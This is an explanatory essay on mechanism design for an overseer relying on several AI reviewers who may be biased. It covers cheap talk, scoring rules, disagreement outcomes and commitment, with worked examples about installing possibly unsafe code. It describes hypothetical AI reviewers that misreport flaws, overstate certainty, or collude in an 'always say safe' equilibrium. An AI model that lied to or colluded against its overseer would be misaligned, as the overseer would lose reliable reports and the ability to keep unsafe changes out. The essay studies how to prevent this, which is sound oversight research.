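# Getting truthful reports from several AI systems that observe the same thing

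## The problem of one overseer and several informed reporters

Decision-makers often depend on people who know more than they do and would prefer a different decision. A patient asks a surgeon whether to operate, and a ministry asks a contractor whether the bridge is finished. Since the 1970s, economists have studied which rules make it worthwhile for such informants to tell the truth. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for their work in this field, called mechanism design. The same problem now arises when several AI systems have examined something that a person cannot judge, and the person must act on their reports.

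Suppose a company is considering a software change that may be unsafe, for example because it contains a flaw that lets intruders in. Two AI reviewers have read the code and know whether the change is safe. The person in charge cannot tell, but must either install it or reject it.

The *state* is the fact that matters, here whether the change is safe or unsafe. The two reviewers are the *reporters* (economists say "senders"), and the person in charge is the *overseer* ("receiver" or "principal"). A reporter's *bias* is the difference between the action it wants and the action the overseer would want if they knew the state. Suppose both reviewers want the change installed whatever it contains, perhaps because training rewarded them whenever someone accepted a piece of code. They then agree with the overseer about safe changes and disagree completely about unsafe ones. A reporter's *stake*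 is the most it can gain, by its own preferences, from changing the overseer's action, which determines how strong a counter-incentive must be.

Before the reports arrive, the overseer can set a rule that determines which action it will take in response to them and, where possible, what rewards it will give. Such a rule is a *mechanism*. "Install if both reviewers report 'safe', otherwise reject" is one, and so is "always reject". A rule influences the reviewers only if they expect the overseer to follow it, but some rules require the overseer to reject in cases where, having seen the reports, it would rather install. *Commitment* is the overseer's ability to bind itself to the rule anyway. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the choice is between two actions, a neutral go-between can stand in for commitment. The go-between collects the reports and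 passes on only a recommendation, and an overseer that sees nothing else is willing to follow the best rule of this kind.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if truthful reporting by all is an equilibrium, meaning that no reporter gains by misreporting if it expects the others to be truthful. Hurwicz, who introduced the idea in 1972, set a stricter requirement, that truth be each party's best choice whatever the others do.

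Sensible-looking rules can fail even the weaker test. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, has them trade at the price halfway between. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. By claiming $80, the same seller gets $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $45, and so does better by lying.

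The mediator can repair the rule by changing what happens when only one of the two is eager to trade (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100). The trade now goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager party $20 of profit. An eager seller then earns $33.33 on average whether they are honest or lie, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both parties does not happen. Many mechanisms similarly get truthful reports by committing to a bad outcome some of the time.

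### Why it is enough to study rules that ask for the truth

The overseer could use many different mechanisms, such as demanding essays, questioning the reporters in several rounds, or letting them bid. By the revelation principle, it only needs to consider incentive-compatible mechanisms that ask each reporter what it observed, because these can produce any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism.

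The proof takes a few lines in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's prize. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, a reporter that observes *t* sends some message *m(t)*. A second mechanism can ask for the observation itself and respond to the answer *t′* as the original would to *m(t′)*. A reporter that observed *t* and answers *t′* then gets what *m(t′)* would have brought it in the original. Since *m(t)* was its best message in that equilibrium, its best answer now is the truth, *t*. Myerson describes this as a mediator who does everyone's lying for them, so a party that could gain by deceiving the mediator could already have gained by deceiving itself.

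The principle can be used to prove limits. If an outcome can't be reached by any rule under which reporters are asked for the truth and give it, no questionnaire, debate or auction can reach it either. The principle does not guarantee the overseer better decisions. Suppose that under some elaborate procedure a reviewer that finds a flaw writes vague praise, and the overseer installs. In the truthful version the reviewer reports the flaw, but the mechanism still installs because it reproduces the decision that the vague praise would have led to.

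The principle guarantees that truthful reporting is *an* equilibrium, but as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses, there may be others. A rule under which two reviewers do well by being honest may let them do just as well if both always report "safe".

### Why one reporter is not enough

Suppose the company has a single reviewer, which wants the change installed whether or not it is safe. By the revelation principle, any mechanism without rewards or checks can be reduced to the probability *s* of installing after the report "safe" and the probability *u* of installing after the report "unsafe". Let *g* > 0 be the reviewer's stake in installation. When the change is unsafe, the reviewer gets *ug* on average from telling the truth and *sg* from lying, so truthfulness requires *u* ≥ *s*. When the change is safe, truthfulness requires *s* ≥ *u*. Both conditions hold only if *s* = *u*,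 in which case the report doesn't affect the decision and the overseer does no better than it would without a reviewer.

A reviewer whose wishes overlap with the overseer's does only slightly better. In the model of Best and colleagues, accepting is worth *ω* + *r* to the receiver and *ω* + *b* to the sender, where *ω* is the state and *b* is larger than *r*. Rejecting is worth nothing to either. When *ω* lies between −*b* and −*r*, the sender wants acceptance and the receiver does not. A lone sender that knows *ω* picks the report with the highest chance of acceptance whenever *ω* is above −*b*, and the report with the lowest chance otherwise. The probability of acceptance can therefore take only two values, and it switches between them at −*b*. The receiver cannot lower this probability in the disputed region without lowering it by the same amount where both want acceptance, so it does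 best either to follow the sender or to ignore it.

Suppose a clean change is worth 10 to the company, a change with a minor flaw −4 and a dangerous one −100, and the reviewer wants everything installed except the dangerous changes. If clean changes and minor flaws are equally common, an approved change is worth 3 on average, so the overseer should install everything the reviewer approves, including the changes with minor flaws. If a change with a minor flaw is worth −15 instead, an approved change is worth −2.5 on average, and the overseer should reject everything. No mechanism of this kind lets the overseer install only the clean changes.

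The overseer can learn more when the action can vary by degrees, for example when the overseer chooses what share of the computers will receive the change. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender that observes a number and a receiver that then chooses an action without having committed to a rule in advance. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. The possible number of intervals depends on the bias, which is the gap between the actions the sender and receiver prefer. In the standard case, where the observed number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and losses grow with the square of the error, a bias of 0.01 permits at most seven intervals and a bias of 0.04 at most four. A bias of 0.12 permits two, so the receiver learns only whether the number is above or below 0.26. With a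 bias of 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing.

Language models do not play this equilibrium by default. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the state, a bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly announced the state plus their bias. A receiver that knows this can subtract the bias to recover the state, so the messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows.

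This does not show that the models stay honest when tempted. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that vagueness only hurts the sender against such a receiver. The strongest model could also follow the equilibrium once the researchers told it how many intervals the equilibrium has, naming a correct one in 84 to 99% of its messages. Finally, the bias was a line in the prompt, and a model's response to that may have little to do with how it acts on a preference it acquired in training.

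If a second reviewer has read the same code, the overseer can compare the two reviewers' reports, and much of the theory is based on that comparison. The overseer also has methods that work on one reporter at a time.

### Rewards and checks

So far, the argument has used only the overseer's choice of action to encourage truthful reports. The overseer can also tie rewards to reports. For an AI system, the reward is usually a score in training, which makes the behaviour that earned it more likely in future. The overseer can also check reports, for example by running the changed software on an isolated machine or paying a specialist to read part of the code. Many rewards depend on such checks, because rewarding accuracy requires something to measure it against.

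If the overseer does learn the state later, it can reward even a lone reporter in such a way that an honest probability is its best answer. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for a stated probability that is highest on average when the stated probability is the one believed. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Their examples include the logarithm of the probability given to what in fact happened, and also the quadratic score, which is twice that probability minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. (They subtract a further 1, which alters no comparison.)

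Suppose a reviewer has read the code imperfectly and believes the change is safe with probability 0.8. If it states 0.8 and the change proves safe, the quadratic score is 2 × 0.8 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.92. If the change proves unsafe, the score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.28. The reviewer's expected score is therefore 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68. Stating 0.6 or 1 instead would lower the expected score. The last column shows the linear score, which is the probability the reviewer gave to the actual outcome.

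| Stated probability of "safe" | Quadratic score if safe | Quadratic score if unsafe | Expected quadratic score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The linear score rewards the reviewer for claiming certainty, although it looks just as natural. Gneiting and Raftery list it as improper because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of whatever they think most likely.

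Such rewards work on language models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training with the confidence penalty. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

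But the researchers already knew the right answers, and the model had nothing to gain from being believed. The software reviewer does have something to gain. In the table, claiming certainty lowers its score by 0.08 points on average. If only certainty will get the change installed, and installation is worth more to the reviewer than 0.08 points, it will claim certainty. The overseer can multiply every score by a hundred, but to know whether that is enough, it needs at least an upper limit on how much installation is worth to the reviewer.

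### Why the question arises for AI

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), asks what information AI models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic. It points researchers to the economics of cheap talk (costless messages that nobody can verify, as in Crawford and Sobel's model), verifiable disclosure, and delegation. The Institute wants this research because some AI safety plans depend on honest answers, and a system that people could trust to be honest might help them supervise or design other systems. The theory may also help determine when people can safely use a system they know is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from theirs. Because several safety proposals have AI models monitor one another, the Institute also wants to know what "independent" has to mean for such models and how to prevent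 collusion.

The Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include the UK AI Security Institute, launched in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. One grant supported *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which rebuilds mechanism design theory for agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown to the designer. The paper proves a version of the revelation principle for agents that can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, a reviewer able to find subtle flaws can pretend to have missed one, but a weaker reviewer cannot point to a flaw it never found.

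AI systems look like easier subjects than people in one respect, because rewards given to them as scores can be free and unlimited in size, as Bergemann and colleagues observe. But whether a large score outweighs a system's stake depends on its preferences, and this makes it doubtful that the economic models carry over. Those models usually assume that the reporters' preferences are known, or at least drawn from a known range, while training shapes an AI system's preferences in ways that nobody can yet determine. Bergemann and colleagues allow that "preferences" may just be shorthand for consistent choices. The mathematics works under that definition if the choices are consistent, but the overseer still would not know what the system's stake is.

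The other doubt concerns whether reports can be checked. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender can say anything without penalty, while in models of disclosure a party can withhold proof but never forge it. A code review has features of both, because a reviewer that reports a flaw can point to a line that the overseer can have someone test, but one that reports "safe" has no such line to show.

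## Comparing reports when both reporters saw the same thing

Suppose both reviewers have read all the code and know for certain whether the change is safe. The overseer can neither reward them nor check their work, so it can only choose an action for each pair of reports. If the reports differ, the overseer knows that one reviewer lied, but not which one. The mechanism therefore needs a *disagreement outcome*, the action it takes when the reports don't match. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if neither reviewer would prefer that outcome to the result of both being honest.

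### When both reviewers want installation

If both reviewers want the change installed whatever it contains, the overseer can install it when both report "safe" and reject it otherwise. If the change is unsafe and one reviewer says so, the overseer will reject it, so the other reviewer gains nothing by reporting "safe". If the change is safe, a reviewer who reports "unsafe" causes a rejection that neither reviewer wants. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, however large the reviewers' stakes are.

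A reviewer that wants installation has no reason to invent a flaw, so when the reports disagree, the overseer can sensibly believe the one that says "unsafe" and reject. The overseer therefore does not need to commit to rejecting in advance.

"Always say safe" is also an equilibrium under this rule. If a reviewer reports a flaw, the change is rejected. If it calls an unsafe change safe, the change is installed when the other reviewer does the same and rejected otherwise, so lying can only help. Honesty is an equilibrium only because each reviewer is sure the other will be honest, and both do better in the equilibrium where every change is installed. To remove the dishonest equilibrium, the overseer must add something to the rule, such as a reward for a reviewer that reports a flaw when the other does not.

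A similar rule works when the action varies by degrees. Let the state be the share of the company's computers that ought to get the change, and suppose both reviewers want a larger share than the overseer does. The overseer can act on the lower of the two reports. If the right share is 40% and one reviewer reports that, the other can't raise the overseer's choice by reporting 50%, and would lower it by reporting 30%. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, trace this rule to an observation in Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001).

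The reviewers have to report without seeing each other's answers. *A model of expertise* mostly studies experts who speak in turn. In that setting, a second expert biased in the same direction as the first never helps, because the second can go along with the first one's exaggeration. A second expert with the opposite bias always helps, and the decision-maker may learn everything if the experts can also rebut each other.

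### When the reviewers want opposite things

Suppose an eager reviewer always wants a change installed and a wary reviewer always wants it rejected. A mismatch is hard to resolve when the eager reviewer reports "safe" and the wary one reports "unsafe", because the eager reviewer lied if the change is unsafe and the wary reviewer lied if it is safe.

Let *p* be the probability that the overseer installs the change after this mismatch. If the overseer rejects a change that both reviewers honestly report as unsafe, the eager reviewer gains by lying unless *p* = 0. If the overseer installs a change that both honestly report as safe, the wary reviewer gains by lying unless *p* = 1. Since *p* can't be both 0 and 1, the overseer can't deter both reviewers by randomizing between installing and rejecting.

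The overseer cannot get even partial information from the reviewers either. Suppose it installs with probability *s* when both report "safe" and *u* when both report "unsafe". The eager reviewer is honest about unsafe changes only if *p* ≤ *u*, and the wary reviewer is honest about safe ones only if *p* ≥ *s*. So *s* ≤ *u*, which means the overseer would install unsafe changes at least as often as safe ones. It would do just as well to ignore both reviewers, and by the revelation principle no debate between them would help.

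A third action can solve the problem if both reviewers dislike it enough. Suppose the overseer can delay the decision and shut the software down for a month. The eager reviewer would rather see the software rejected than shut down, and the wary reviewer would rather see it installed. If the overseer orders the shutdown whenever their reports differ, neither reviewer gains by lying. The overseer only needs to know how each reviewer ranks the three outcomes.

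If the overseer knows more than how each reviewer ranks the outcomes, it can use the shutdown less often. Suppose each reviewer values the decision it prefers, installing or rejecting, 1 more than the decision it opposes, and values a shutdown 1 less than the decision it opposes. After a mismatch, the overseer can install, reject or shut down with probability one third each. An eager reviewer that lies about an unsafe change then gains 1 a third of the time and loses 1 a third of the time, so on average it gains nothing by lying. The same is true of a wary reviewer that lies about a safe change. If the shutdown is worse than the opposed decision by *c* for the eager reviewer and *d* for the wary one, its probability must be at least 1/(1 + *c* + *d*) for neither to gain by lying.

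As long as both reviewers know the state and report it, the shutdown never happens and the overseer loses nothing by threatening it. If they sometimes misread the code, honest reports will occasionally differ, and the overseer will have to accept the losses from some shutdowns.

### What a disagreement outcome must satisfy

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) give the general condition in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, building on work by Marco Battaglini. Suppose one reporter says the state is *x* and the other says it is *y*. Either the state is *y* and the reporter that said *x* lied, or the state is *x* and the reporter that said *y* lied. The overseer needs an action that neither possible liar prefers to the action its honest report would have produced. If such an action exists for every pair of different reports, truthful reporting is an equilibrium and the overseer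 always learns the state. Otherwise, no equilibrium reveals every state.

The condition doesn't depend on how likely each state is, so the overseer can check it without assigning probabilities. But if it fails at one pair of states, other states are affected too. Ambrus and Takahashi show that there are then two regions of states such that, in any equilibrium, the overseer's action differs from the right one by at least some fixed amount everywhere in one of the regions.

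When three reporters all know the state, the overseer can act on any report that at least two of them give. A single liar then can't change what the overseer does, so telling the truth is an equilibrium whatever the reporters want. For the same reason, all three telling any given lie is also an equilibrium.

For example, suppose the right share of computers is a number between 0 and 1, and each of two reviewers has a loss equal to the squared distance from its preferred share. The eager reviewer prefers a share 0.1 above the right one, and the wary reviewer prefers a share 0.1 below it. The eager reviewer reports 0.6 and the wary one reports 0.5.

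If the truth is 0.5, the eager reviewer lied and would prefer a share of 0.6, so it gains from any share between 0.5 and 0.7. If the truth is 0.6, the wary reviewer lied and would prefer 0.5, so it gains from any share between 0.4 and 0.6. Splitting the difference at 0.55 would therefore reward whichever reviewer lied. To avoid rewarding the lie, the overseer must choose 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more.

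A larger bias widens the range of shares that the overseer must avoid. When the two reports are close together, that range extends about twice the bias to either side of them. If the reports are near 0.5 and the bias is above 1/4, the range covers every share from 0 to 1, so the overseer has no deterrent.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, use this freedom to respond differently to different mismatches. They amend a 1989 model by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, in which a legislature hears from two committees with opposed biases and responds to every mismatch with the middle action, 0.5. That response works badly when the state is near the middle. If the right share is 0.45, the eager reviewer prefers 0.5 and can get it by disagreeing on purpose. With a bias of 0.1, the legislature therefore learns nothing about states between 0.3 and 0.7. In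 Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the response depends on both reports, and the legislature always learns the state if the bias is at most 1/4.

Formulas collected by Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, make it possible to compare the overseer's average squared error when all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely:

| Who reports | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
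|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One reporter | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Two opposed reporters, every mismatch leads to 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Two opposed reporters, the response depends on both reports | 0 | 0 |

Battaglini and colleagues also ran the game with students in Hong Kong. In the version closest to this one, 120 of them played 30 rounds in groups of two senders and one receiver, with states from 0 to 100 and biases of 10 or 20. For each unit increase in the state, receivers' actions rose by 0.85 with the smaller bias and by 0.60 with the larger one, compared with 1 if they had learned every state. When the messages conflicted, receivers tended to ignore both and choose an action near 50. Overall, they did not do significantly better with two senders than with one.

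The students could choose any action after reading the messages, and nobody had told them how to respond to a mismatch. An overseer can avoid freezing in this way by fixing its response in advance, but the reporters would still have to understand the rule and expect the overseer to follow it.

### What commitment adds

If the overseer can't commit in advance to how it will respond to a mismatch, its response must be the best action given what it believes about the state. But if it expects truthful reports, it expects no mismatches, and the usual definition of equilibrium for such games allows it to believe almost anything when one occurs.

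This makes some of the equilibria implausible. If the overseer responds to reports of 0.6 and 0.5 by choosing 0.7, it must believe that the state is 0.7 on average, although neither reviewer reported that. Battaglini and colleagues point out that if reporters make rare, independent mistakes, one mistake is much more likely than two. The overseer should then expect a state between 0.5 and 0.6, and every action in that range rewards at least one possible liar. A committed overseer can choose 0.7 without believing that the state is 0.7 on average.

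In the software example, whether the shutdown is a credible threat depends on what it costs the company. Suppose rejecting a safe change costs 10, installing an unsafe one costs 100, and the shutdown costs 2 either way. The shutdown is then the best action whenever the probability that the change is safe is between 0.2 and 0.98, so an overseer that is unsure whom to believe would choose it willingly. If the shutdown costs 12, rejection is always better than the shutdown because it costs at most 10. The threat will then not deter reviewers that know this unless the overseer has committed to the shutdown in advance.

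Commitment also lets the overseer use lotteries. In the example about the share of computers, the overseer could respond to every mismatch by flipping a coin to choose 0 or 1 as the share. Whatever share a reviewer wants, the average squared distance between that share and the result is then at least 1/4. If the reviewer tells the truth, the squared distance is only the square of its bias, so the coin flip deters lying for any bias up to 1/2. That is twice the limit in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, and the overseer does not need to tailor its response to the reports. The threat works because these reviewers' losses grow disproportionately with the size of the miss, whereas reviewers that care only about which of two actions is taken don't mind the risk in itself.

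Without commitment, an overseer with squared losses would never flip the coin, because it would always prefer the average of the two shares. Ambrus and Takahashi note that several rounds of messages, or reporters that randomise what they say, can also introduce some randomness. But when biases are large enough, this added randomness no longer makes full revelation possible where a single round could not.

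Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2013) generalize this threshold in *Decision rules revealing commonly known events*. They prove that the principal can learn anything that is common knowledge between two experts if each expert's bias is smaller than the radius of the smallest ball containing all possible actions. For shares between 0 and 1, that radius is 1/2. The result holds whatever the parties believe about everything else. In *Decision Rules for Experts with Opposing Interests*, they show that when two experts have opposing interests, a committed decision-maker loses nothing by responding to every mismatch between their reports in the same way.

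Commitment can be useful even when the overseer cannot learn everything. Emons and Fluet (2019) study two informed parties with opposed interests who must pay to make a report, for example because a laboratory has to confirm it. The parties never reveal all they know, but the decision-maker can still gain by committing to a rule it would later regret, and sometimes by committing not to listen to one of the parties.

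### Large biases and a common worst outcome

When biases are small compared with the range of possible states, some distant action will deter both reporters. Ambrus and Takahashi show that this holds whenever the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. Full revelation is therefore always possible if the range of states has no limit.

Large biases are harder to deal with when the range is limited. As a reporter's bias grows, the reporter cares almost only about how far the action moves in the direction of that bias. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that the overseer can learn every state, however large the biases become, only if some possible state is the worst point for both reporters. The overseer can then respond to any mismatch between the reports with the action that suits that state.

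In one example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than the policymaker would, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Giving everything to healthcare is the worst outcome for both, so the threat of it deters both from lying, however strong their biases are. If one analyst wanted more for education and the other wanted less, no single budget would be worst for both.

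The shape of the set of possible states matters as well. If the states fill a disc with a radius of 1, two reporters have the same worst point only if their biases point in exactly the same direction. If the directions differ, the overseer can learn every state only if neither bias is larger than 1. In a square, a corner can be the worst point for both reporters even if their biases differ somewhat, for example when both want more of two things but in different proportions.

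Suppose the two reporters in a square of side 1 disagree about whether there should be more or less of something. If one of them has a bias of more than 1/2 along both sides, full revelation fails however small the other's bias is. Without full revelation, the overseer may make only a slight error or may learn nothing. If the other reporter's bias is tiny, the overseer can listen to that reporter alone and lose very little.

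### When the overseer does not know the biases

Meyer and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that the overseer knows what each reporter wants. In their model, only the reporter knows its own bias. The overseer knows a range of directions in which the bias may point, but the bias may be any size. The overseer also cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to the reports.

Let *θ* be the true state, *b* a possible direction of the bias and *t* its size, so that the reporter wants *θ* + *tb*. Taking *b* to have length 1, telling the truth costs the reporter *t*². If lying leads to the disagreement outcome *y*, the cost is |*y* − *θ* − *tb*|². Multiplying this out, the lie pays when

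|*y* − *θ*|² < 2*t* *b*·(*y* − *θ*).

The term *b*·(*y* − *θ*) measures how far *y* lies beyond the truth in the direction of the bias. A reporter with a large enough bias gains from lying if this term is positive, but no reporter gains if it is zero or negative. An overseer that does not know *t* must therefore choose a disagreement outcome that is no further along the bias than the truth. If it does not know the direction either, this must hold for every possible direction and for whichever reporter is lying.

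Suppose the company must decide how widely to install two changes. One reviewer says the right shares are 60% for change A and 30% for change B, and the other says 50% for each. The overseer knows that both reviewers want more of both changes, but not how much more or in what proportion. The overseer can take the lower figure for each change, which gives 50% for A and 30% for B. Whichever reviewer lied, the company then installs no more of either change than it would if both had told the truth. Meyer and colleagues call this the min rule, and it extends the idea of acting on the lower of two reports.

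Now suppose the overseer is less sure what the reviewers want. It knows they want more of change A, but for each extra point of A they may want up to one point more or one point less of B. The outcome of 50% and 30% no longer works, because a reviewer that wants less of B might lie to bring it about. The overseer has to cut change A enough to outweigh any gain on B. Installing each change on 45% of the computers does this, whichever reviewer is lying.

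With this wider range of biases, the overseer may have no possible action that deters lying. If one reviewer reports 0% and 30% and the other reports 0% and 50%, it would have to install change A on fewer than 0% of the computers. Meyer and colleagues show that it is enough to check for this problem along the edge of the set of possible actions. In two dimensions, full revelation fails if, at some smooth point of the edge, the direction pointing straight inwards lies strictly inside the range of possible biases. Any move from such a point, whether into the set or along the edge, helps some possible reporter. If no such point exists, the overseer can deter large lies as well as small ones.

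Uncertainty within the range does no further harm if the range has finitely many extreme directions and the overseer treats both reporters alike. Meyer and colleagues prove that if the overseer could learn the state when it knew the pair of directions, for every pair in the combined range, then it can also learn the state without knowing the pair. This is surprising because an overseer that knew the directions could choose a different outcome for each pair, while an uncertain one must find a single outcome that deters every pair.

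Under the same conditions, the overseer can also respond mildly to small mismatches. Ambrus and Takahashi worried that many equilibria punish even a tiny discrepancy with a distant action, which would be a poor way to treat an honest mistake. For two-dimensional sets with a smooth edge, they found that every fully revealing equilibrium has this problem unless the biases point in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues show that if the biases may be of any size and full revelation is possible, the overseer can achieve it while keeping the response near the reports whenever they are close to each other. With the min rule, a difference of one percentage point between two reports moves the decision by about one percentage point.

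Reporters with exactly opposite biases remain a problem. Suppose the eager reviewer wants a larger share, the wary one wants a smaller share, and the overseer doesn't know how much larger or smaller. When their reports disagree, the overseer must choose a share no higher than the wary reviewer's report and no lower than the eager reviewer's, which is impossible if the eager reviewer named the higher figure. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium and the coin flip avoid this only because the overseer knows an upper limit on the biases. Without that limit, the overseer needs an outcome such as the shutdown, which each reviewer likes even less than the decision it opposes.

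## When reporters see different or noisy parts of the state

The rules so far depend on both reviewers reading the same code without error. Reviewers may read different things and sometimes misread them, which affects how well the overseer can check one report against another. Information is *shared* if all reporters observed the same facts, apart from occasional mistakes. It is *overlapping* if their observations differ but each is a clue to what the others probably saw, as when several reviewers run different tests for the same flaw. It is *divided* if each reporter holds a piece of the state that gives no clue to the other pieces, as when one reviewer reads only the login code and another reads only the payment code.

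### When honest reports sometimes differ

Suppose two reviewers want every change installed, and an overseer installs a change only if both report "safe". Half of all changes are safe, and each reviewer independently misreads one change in a hundred, so honest reports differ about 2% of the time. A reviewer that sees a flaw and reports it can't get the change installed. If it reports "safe" instead, there is about a 2% chance that the other reviewer, reporting honestly, has also reported "safe". Lying therefore raises the chance of installation, and honesty is no longer an equilibrium, however rare the errors are.

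The overseer can fix the rule by sometimes ordering the shutdown after a mismatch. Suppose each reviewer assigns a value of 1 to installation, 0 to rejection and −1 to a shutdown. Let *e* be the probability that honest reports differ, and let *q* be the probability that the overseer responds to a mismatch with a shutdown rather than a rejection. A reviewer that sees a flaw expects a payoff of −*eq* if it reports honestly and *e* − (1 − *e*)*q* if it lies. Honesty is at least as good if *q* ≥ *e*/(1 − 2*e*), which is about 2.1% here. At that rate, the overseer shuts the software down for about one change in 2,500.

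If each reviewer misreads one change in ten, honest reports differ 18% of the time and *q* must be at least 28%. The overseer then orders a shutdown for 5% of changes even though both reviewers report honestly. *q* must rise in proportion to the reviewers' stake in installation.

Errors also undermine the rule of acting on the lower of two recommended shares. A reviewer that wants a larger share can always recommend 100%. This raises the decision if the other reviewer's honest figure is higher than its own honest figure would have been, and otherwise changes nothing.

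### Almost full revelation without commitment

When honest reporters can make mistakes, an overseer that can't commit in advance to how it will respond often does best by compromising between two reports that disagree, which can reward a liar.

*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) studies reporters that usually observe the state exactly but occasionally see a random value unrelated to it. Battaglini (2002) showed that with such errors, two reporters with large enough opposite biases cannot fully reveal a one-dimensional state. Ambrus and Lu get close to full revelation by asking each reporter for only half of the answer.

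Suppose the right share of computers is between 0 and 100%. The overseer divides this range into ten blocks of ten percentage points, and each block into ten cells of one point. One reviewer reports the cell's position within its block. The other reports that position plus the block's number minus 1, subtracting 10 if the result is above 10. A share of 42.5% is in the third cell of the fifth block, so the honest reports are 3 and 7. No other cell produces that pair, although each number alone fits ten cells, one in each block.

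A lie by either reviewer moves the overseer's decision by at least nine points. If the first reviewer reports 2 instead of 3, the pair of reports identifies the second cell of the sixth block, and the overseer chooses 51.5%. If it reports 4, the overseer chooses 33.5%. With squared losses, a reviewer whose bias is under four points therefore does best by reporting truthfully, and the overseer learns the right share to within half a point. A single reporter with a bias just under four points could reveal at most which of four intervals contains the share.

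Every pair of numbers can come from honest reports, so the overseer always has a sound basis for its beliefs. Each reviewer strictly prefers to report the truth, so it will still do so if the chance of misreading is small enough. But when a reviewer misreads, the decision can be wrong by tens of points.

The scheme needs the range of states to be large compared with the biases. A lie moves the decision by roughly a block or more, so the blocks must be wide enough for that shift to deter lying. If the range doubles and the biases stay the same, the overseer can use twice as many blocks with twice as many cells in each, which halves the width of a cell.

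The errors must also be rare. If both reviewers constantly misjudge the share by a fraction of a point, one that sees a value near the edge of a cell can't tell which cell the other saw. A mismatch would move the decision by about a block, so the reviewer may bias its report to avoid the worse mistake. The other reviewer may then adjust its own report in response, and the scheme can fail.

For small, constant errors, Ambrus and Lu offer two alternatives. One requires an unlimited range of states and uses a mediator that responds to incompatible reports with a lottery over extreme actions. The other uses two rounds of messages and makes stricter assumptions about the errors. One reporter first announces cell boundaries chosen so that both observations are certain to fall in the same cell.

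Lu (2017) shows that if an equilibrium must hold under a broad class of beliefs the parties might have about observation errors, the reporters reveal only which interval the state lies in. Full revelation is then impossible, however large the range of possible states.

An overseer who can commit to a response in advance can use a simpler mechanism. Ambrus and Lu point out that threatening a lottery between the two extreme actions still deters lying when errors are rare, because a lie almost always triggers the lottery, while an honest report triggers it only if someone has misread the state. The overseer must still carry out the lottery when an honest mistake triggers it.

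### Many reporters with overlapping information

With more reporters, the overseer can compare each report with the majority. *Aggregation of expert opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2009) shows that an overseer that commits in advance to how it will use the reports needs to distort its decisions only slightly if the reporters are very accurate or very numerous.

In one example, an army commander asks each field officer whether the enemy is strong or weak, and which action the officer would like. The commander usually follows the majority's assessment. With a small probability, the commander instead picks one officer at random. If that officer's assessment agrees with the majority's, the commander takes the action the officer asked for. Otherwise, the commander chooses an action at random.

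Suppose an overseer uses this mechanism with reviewers that want every change installed. A reviewer that has seen a flaw gains from hiding it only if the others are evenly split. Under scrutiny it loses from hiding the flaw, because its report is then less likely to match the majority. Both the gain and the loss are proportional to its stake in installation, so the stake cancels out. The table shows how often the overseer must use scrutiny if half of all changes are safe and the reviewers err independently.

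| Number of reviewers | Accuracy of each | Smallest share of decisions under scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 70% | 89% |
| 9 | 90% | 9% |
| 9 | 99% | 0.001% |
| 101 | 70% | 0.7% |

Scrutiny carries a risk, because a reviewer that passes it can get an unsafe change installed. With nine reviewers of 70% accuracy, the mechanism is nearly useless. Increasing the number to 101 reduces each reviewer's chance of facing scrutiny, but reduces its chance of tipping the majority much more. Gerardi and colleagues prove that this holds generally as the number of reporters grows.

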